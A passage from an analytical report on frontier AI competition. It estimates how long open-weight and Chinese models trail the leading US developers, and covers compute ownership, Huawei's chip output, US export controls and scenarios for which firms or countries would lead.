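The table also shows how far the follower trails the leader in time, which doesn't depend on the choice of measure. In year four the follower is where the leader was in year 2.2, and in year ten it is where the leader was in year 5.5. The gap grows by about five months every year, even while the follower's score on one-hour tasks is catching up to the leader's.

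### Converting a compute gap into months

If two developers have equally good methods and their effective compute grows at the same rate, the follower's lag is

lag in years = ln(compute gap) / ln(yearly growth of effective compute)

| Effective compute grows each year | 3-fold gap | 10-fold gap | 100-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-fold | 5 months | 10 months | 21 months |
| 3.92-fold (spending flat) | 10 months | 20 months | 40 months |
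| 3-fold | 12 months | 25 months | 50 months |

Slower progress therefore makes the same lead last longer. If effective compute grows 14-fold a year and this adds 15 points a year to the Epoch index, a tenfold gap equals about 13 points. When everyone slows down, the gap is still 13 points, but the follower needs 20 or 25 months to gain them instead of 10.

A spending slowdown could protect whoever was ahead when it began, but only if the followers slowed down too. A follower that kept raising its budget after the leader stopped would close the gap in compute.

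### Access, performance and secrets

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects of cheaper AI in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The access effect lets more developers afford a given capability each year, because it costs less to train. The performance effect lets developers, including the leader, train a better model each year on the same budget.

If a new capability costs $1 billion to train and the cost falls 3.92-fold a year, a developer with $100 million can reach it after 20 months, and one with $10 million after 40. But after the first 20 months, the leader's $1 billion buys ten times as much effective compute as before, so the leader is still ahead even though the capability has spread.

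Pilz and colleagues describe several factors that can change how long a lead lasts or how much it is worth. If performance on a task has a ceiling, competitors catch up after the leader reaches it, as happened with recognizing handwritten digits, where programs passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. Even then, the leader can keep its customers, for example by building its model into products they already use. In trading or litigation, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a slightly better model may bring most of the rewards.

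Followers also need to learn the leader's methods. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues observed that as companies stopped publishing, their methods came to spread mainly through employees who changed jobs. Followers also learn methods through leaks and independent discovery. Some leaders have custom chips that followers can't buy on the same terms. If enough progress becomes private, followers improve more slowly. Fogelson and colleagues note that measures with an upper limit still converge eventually as long as some progress is shared, but convergence could take decades.

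### Learning from the leader's model

Distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, lets followers get around some of this secrecy. A follower can train on the answers that the leader's model gives to many tasks, without paying for all the failed experiments that went into developing that model.

*America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, argues that distillation matters most when a developer already has a strong model and wants to bring it near the frontier. It also credits Chinese developers with excellent researchers, substantial compute and good pre-trained models of their own. Sequoia expects enforcement to make large-scale distillation slower and more expensive without ending it.

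A follower can't copy the leader's model until it has access to the model's answers, so the leader can delay copying by keeping its best model for internal use. But the leader then gives up sales revenue that it may need to fund its next model.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models offer the best public test of these theories. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download and run the models. Many of these developers have much less compute than the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two of them, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined.

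In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the frontier had not been significantly better. The lag was six months if the open model had to score strictly higher than the older closed model. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. At 15 points a year, that is a little over six months, so the six-month figure looks like the better summary.

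*How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis by the team behind the WeirdML benchmark, instead recorded when a closed model and an open model each first passed a given score on 17 benchmarks. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these scores in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed them 4.3 months later, in January 2025.

| Measure | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch index, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
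| Epoch index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI |
| Nine public benchmarks, 2026 | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models* |
| Eight private benchmarks, 2026 | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models* |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* |

The table's figure for private benchmarks is a better guide to general ability than its figure for public ones, because developers can train on public questions or very similar ones, and the developers of open models probably do so more. But the private figure may overstate the closed models' lead. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes serve them badly, and OpenAI had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks.

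If leaders have about ten times as much compute as followers, equal methods would imply a lag of 10 months. A lag of four months would mean that followers save about three quarters of the compute they would otherwise need, through distillation and other help. A lag of eight to ten months would mean they save between 10% and 40%. The private tests therefore suggest that compute explains most of the lag, and that copying helps followers less than the headline figures imply.

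In the theory, a developer that kept its budget fixed from March 2023 and got no special help would have been about 17 months behind by May 2026. Open-weight models are closer than that on every measure in the table, partly because their developers have been spending more. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used three times as much training compute for V4-Pro in April 2026 as it had for V3 sixteen months earlier.

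The lag isn't clearly shrinking either. On the Epoch index it went from 3 months and 7 points to 4 months and 8 points, a small change given the margins of error. On the 17 benchmarks it was shortest in January 2025, when R1 came out, and has grown since.

The frontier moves in jumps, so the measured lead also depends on when it is measured. In June 2026, yaroslavvb found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) that the open model GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had just come out and scored 9 points higher on the same index, and nobody could yet say how long open models would need to catch up. By mid-July, a new model from Moonshot rivaled Fable on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), though matching a few prominent results is easier than matching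 a model's full range of abilities.

Commercial use is a harder test of whether open models are catching up. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

### Changes at the top

Among the biggest spenders, the lead has changed often. In Epoch AI's table, the top score passed from OpenAI to Google in November 2025, back to OpenAI in December, to Google in February 2026 and to OpenAI again in March. Google's lead in November was 3.5 points, or about three months of progress. The later leads were about a point or less, while the uncertainty range for each score is around ten points wide. The scores therefore can't show who was really ahead, and some changes may only reflect who released a model that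 month. They do suggest that no company selling its models publicly was far ahead of the others.

More compute didn't guarantee first place either. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 with over seven times as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-5. GPT-5 came out a month later and scored 2.6 points higher. Epoch AI labels both compute figures speculative, but the comparison is consistent with the large differences in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found between developers.

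Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, studied a wider field of models using LM Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers without a fixed set of questions. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, in which a 100-point advantage means winning about 64% of comparisons. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model fell by 53%, the gap to the twentieth by 61%, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66%.

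A company can crowd the rankings by releasing several similar models, so the researchers also counted companies. The number of companies with a model within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. Developers improved most where they were weakest. For every extra 10 points a developer trailed the best rival in a category such as mathematics or creative writing, its next main model gained 4.8 more points in that category. Noise can produce some of this pattern, because a model whose rating is low by chance will tend to have a better-rated successor, but the researchers estimated that noise accounts for well under half of it.

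Raman and colleagues don't claim that leaderboards caused the convergence. The ratings may also exaggerate it. Elo has no maximum in principle, but voters can't reward an improvement they don't notice, and two models that both answer an ordinary question well will split the votes. LM Arena could then behave like a test with a maximum score, even if only one of the models could work alone for a week.

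### What a fixed capability costs

Falling prices are the clearest sign of the access effect. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell about 3.8-fold a year, close to the 3.92-fold that Gundlach and colleagues assume. Two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3 for at least $4.6 million, the company Mosaic claimed to have matched it for a tenth of the price.

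Small models also catch up on tests with a maximum score. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters got 15% on a set of grade-school mathematics problems in July 2023, and a Granite model with 8 billion got 93% in May 2026 (RedMonk, 2026). The best models had effectively solved the test by 2024, so they could not extend their lead on it. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap between the best model at any price and the best one costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens also narrowed on MMLU-Pro, a harder test. When they grouped models by size instead of price, the gap seemed to be constant or growing, but they had too little data to be sure.

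For customers with routine work, a lower price can matter more than greater ability. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many everyday tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. A leading developer can charge a premium for such tasks only until a cheaper model does them well enough, and must then make its money from work that cheaper models still can't do.

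So far customers have spread their business across more companies without moving to the weakest models. Raman and colleagues also examined OpenRouter, a service that sells software developers access to many companies' models. Models within 150 Elo points of the leader handled 70% of the tokens. The number of companies whose models were used there, adjusted for their unequal shares, rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026.

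## Which companies and countries would lead under which assumptions?

The United States leads China in both compute and capability, but its lead in compute is much larger. Whether the compute lead widens the capability lead depends on the returns to compute, how quickly methods spread and how much AI speeds up research. It also depends on whether chips or electricity run short first, because China is weak in chips and strong in electricity.

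### Who has the compute

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. These figures come from customs and production data, so they show where the chips are but not who owns them.

China's share of AI compute is smaller when measured by ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI puts at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). Adding the central figure raises China's share to 8 or 9%. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats similar data on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds, because China reveals little about them.

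Five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024, and Google alone owned about a quarter. But they rent out much of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives rough estimates of what each leading developer could use:

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Where the compute comes from |
|---|---|---|
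| Google DeepMind | Probably a little under 2 million | Google's own |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Probably fewer than OpenAI | Mostly Meta's own, shared with its advertising and feeds |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| xAI | 600,000–700,000 | Mostly its own |
| All Chinese companies together | About 1 million | Their own, excluding smuggled chips and chips rented abroad |

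All Chinese companies together owned about as much compute as Anthropic rented. Anthropic has also been gaining on OpenAI. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023 came from the United States. In Epoch's data to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. In a newer comparison of cyber skills, the best open-weight model as of October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier.

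Stanford University's 2026 AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed" and found that the best US model led by only 2.7% in March, according to Business Today (2026). An earlier edition measured this gap with LM Arena ratings. If the new one does too, 2.7% of a rating near 1,500 is about 40 points, and voters would prefer the US model's answer about 56% of the time. Such votes can hide differences on harder work, so Epoch AI's seven-month figure is the better guide to the frontier.

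### China's chips and electricity

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its best, the Ascend 950, does about half as many 8-bit calculations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's output for the year would therefore be about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

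High-bandwidth memory is the main obstacle for Huawei, which has been using up its stocks of foreign memory. With only Chinese memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China produced in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

The memory shortage should ease towards 2030, but Huawei's manufacturing partner, SMIC, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, and Chinese-made equivalents probably won't arrive until after 2030. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three or four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

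China has far more electricity to spare than the United States. It generates more than twice as much and is adding capacity faster. In October 2025 OpenAI warned the US government of an "electron gap", because China had added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51 GW. Much of the new Chinese capacity is solar and wind, which on average produce well below their maximum output, but the difference is still large.

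China could power many times more AI chips than it can make. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data center in Inner Mongolia that runs 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW, or about 2.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, Huawei's entire 2026 output of AI chips would need less than 2 GW.

### What the United States lets China buy

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In January 2026 it relaxed the rules for Nvidia's H200, which is older than the company's still-banned Blackwell and Rubin chips. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the Commerce Department reviews each application, shipments to China can't exceed half of those to US customers, and the chips go through the United States for testing and a 25% tariff.

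Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could allow exports of up to a million H200 chips to China. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so a million of them would provide more compute than Huawei will produce all year.

Few of Nvidia's H200 chips have reached mainland China, largely because Beijing wants its companies to buy Chinese ones. By May the United States had approved ten buyers for up to 75,000 chips each, but none had received any, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Several large internet companies have since obtained about 10,000 each, and around 600,000 are in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

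On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped these shipments, without giving a reason. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the third quarter. If that were payment for all the chips in Hong Kong, each would have cost only $4,000, which is too low. Nvidia must have sold most of them in other quarters or not yet counted them as sales.

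Chinese companies have also been renting advanced chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centers there sold computing time to China.

A Commerce Department rule issued on 16 November targets this trade. Exporters will need a license to supply any data center in the world that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than a set amount of compute. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Meta used 16,000 H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B. Exporters will also need licenses to send advanced chips to Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries, though many US companies there are exempt.

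National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) expected the rule to take effect on 19 November. The rule could face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency responsible had supported a bill to give it this power, apparently because it thought it needed legislation.

### Have the controls slowed China?

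Chinese developers go to great lengths to get American chips, which suggests that Chinese ones aren't an adequate substitute. SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of one of DeepSeek's models. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, poorly documented and unstable. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that a study found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models that suggest developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. It also quotes Tencent's president, Martin Lau, who said the new rule on renting "sets everyone back in China".

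Rented compute seems to matter more to China than licensed chips. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might cut Nvidia's data-center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That is around five or six times annual licensed sales at the third quarter's rate, though some of the lost revenue may be from chips the five countries would have bought for their own use. Nvidia expects no loss, because other customers are waiting for the chips.

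Critics of the export controls argue that they have pushed China to develop its own chips. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Chinese companies stepped up this work after the first bans in 2022. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* adds that Chinese chips now run popular models and are starting to train them. Beijing's refusal of the H200s suggests that it will accept less compute now to become independent later. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire argues that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. Epoch AI's production estimates support his claim about Huawei, at least until 2030.

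Export controls have clearly limited China's compute. Their effect on its models is harder to judge, because nobody knows how good those models would be with unlimited chips, and because smuggling and renting chips have weakened the controls. The restrictions on chipmaking machines look the most durable. A lithography machine is harder to smuggle than a few servers because it is the size of a bus, and it needs its maker's engineers to keep it running.

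### If returns to compute stay steady

Steady returns to compute favor the United States and, within it, the companies that add compute fastest. Mertens and colleagues draw this conclusion from their finding that compute explains most of frontier performance. They think no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute than its rivals.

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. If the compute of their leading developers differed by the same factor and their methods were equally good, the formula from the previous section would put China nine months behind, close to the measured seven months. If US compute tripled every year while China's doubled, the lag would grow by about two months a year.

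Compute may also become concentrated in fewer companies. AI 2027's compute forecast predicts that the two or three largest developers will each reach a share of 15 to 20%. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and passes 80% within five. Once they have little share left to gain, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if the whole industry did too, which would require the industry's capital spending to more than double every year.

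### If returns fall quickly and methods spread

Gundlach and colleagues' *Meek Models* argument depends on this assumption, which favors followers, including China's open-weight developers. Followers can catch up very fast below the frontier. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the compute needed for a modest score fell almost 8,000-fold instead of 50-fold.

State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicts that a Chinese lab will overtake the American leaders on a major leaderboard. If the top models are nearly equal, one well-timed release could be enough. Overtaking them that way would be weak evidence of a lasting lead, because in *Meek Models* the follower gets ever closer to the leader but never passes it. To stay in front, a Chinese developer would also need better methods or more compute.

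When many companies have similar models, those that already have customers, such as Google, Microsoft and Meta, gain the advantage. China's developers haven't yet turned their progress into comparable sales. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue.

### If AI research compounds a small lead

When AI systems do the research, a lead of a few months can become much more valuable. Suppose two developers have the same number of chips and learn nothing from each other, but one is six months ahead. If returns to research effort are 1.25 and the first doubling takes eight months, as in the earlier example, the leader's algorithms start out 1.6 times as efficient as the follower's. Just under four years later, they are 5.2 times as efficient, because the follower is still six months behind but the leader now makes far more progress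 in six months. If returns are 0.8, the leader's efficiency advantage instead shrinks from 1.8-fold to 1.1-fold.

The assumption that AI speeds up AI research favors whichever developer has the best internal models and enough chips to run them, which at present means an American company. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in speed is consistent with this, although Anthropic's rivals may have sped up too. In the *AI 2027* scenario, a US company pulls ahead by using AI to do research, and China steals one of its models to keep up. The possibility of theft seriously weakens any forecast of this kind, because a rival that copies the model gains months of progress at once.

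Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* applies similar reasoning to whole economies. If AI and robots did most of the work, a larger economy could build more of both and improve them faster, so its growth rate might rise as it got bigger. Suppose growth rates are proportional to output and one country starts twice as large as another. By the time the leader has grown tenfold, it is 11 times as large as the other country. If both had grown at the same constant rate, the leader would still be twice as large.

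The follower would fall behind much less if it could buy or copy the leader's technology. It is also unclear which country would lead. The United States has more AI compute, but China is ahead in robots, according to Caixin Global (2026), and can expand its power supply faster.

### If power becomes the limit instead of chips

OpenAI's warning about the "electron gap" assumes that electricity will decide who can keep building. If so, China would benefit most, but only if it had enough chips to use its electricity. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share of AI compute, measured in gigawatts, will rise from about 11% to 15% by 2031, while the United States will still have close to 70%.

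Measuring in gigawatts also overstates China's position. It has 11% of the power but just over 5% of the computing power, so its chips do less than half as much calculation per watt as everyone else's. Efficient chips become more valuable when power is scarce. Nvidia claims that its Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much per megawatt as the previous generation, and the United States doesn't let China buy them.

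Until about 2030, a power shortage would probably help China less than it would help countries that have spare electricity and can buy American chips, such as the United Arab Emirates, where Abu Dhabi plans a 5 GW data center campus. After that, China would gain a good deal if it learned to make advanced lithography machines and enough memory while US companies were still waiting for grid connections.

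### Cloud owners and the labs that rent from them

If AI earns high returns soon, OpenAI and Anthropic can use their revenue to take a larger share of the world's compute. In that case, owning chips matters less than having customers for them. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

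Customers can also move quickly between labs. By April 2026 Anthropic's share of US companies' AI spending had risen to 40%, while OpenAI's had fallen from 50% to 27%, according to Quartz (2026).

If returns come late, the cloud owners have the advantage. Google can use idle chips for search and advertising or rent them out, whereas a lab with fixed contracts has to keep paying for chips it isn't using. OpenAI looks more exposed to a delay than Anthropic. Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B* reports that OpenAI didn't expect to break even until 2030, while Anthropic projected positive cash flow by 2027. OpenAI also planned to invest about $600 billion in chips and data centers through 2030, partly with money it had yet to raise.

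The cloud owners would suffer too if the labs couldn't pay, since the labs are among their largest customers. Google seems the best protected, because it has its own frontier models, its own chips and a stake in Anthropic. In China, Alibaba and Tencent could wait longer for returns than the startups, because they have other profitable businesses.

### What would count against each assumption

| Assumption | Who benefits | Evidence against it |
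|---|---|---|
| Returns to compute stay steady | The United States, and the developers adding compute fastest | A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute matches it on private tests for a year |
| Returns fall quickly and methods spread | Chinese and other open-weight developers, and companies with many existing customers | Followers fall further behind each year on private tests and long tasks |
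| AI research compounds a small lead | The developer with the best internal models, at present an American one | Heavy use of AI researchers speeds up progress once, and rivals then catch up at the usual pace |
| Power replaces chips as the main limit | Countries with spare power and access to good chips, and China if it can make its own | US compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year while Chinese sites with power wait for chips |
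| Financial returns come early | OpenAI and Anthropic | The labs cancel orders or rent out capacity they can't use |
| Financial returns come late | Google and other cash-rich cloud owners | The labs pay for their commitments out of revenue and keep gaining share of the world's compute |
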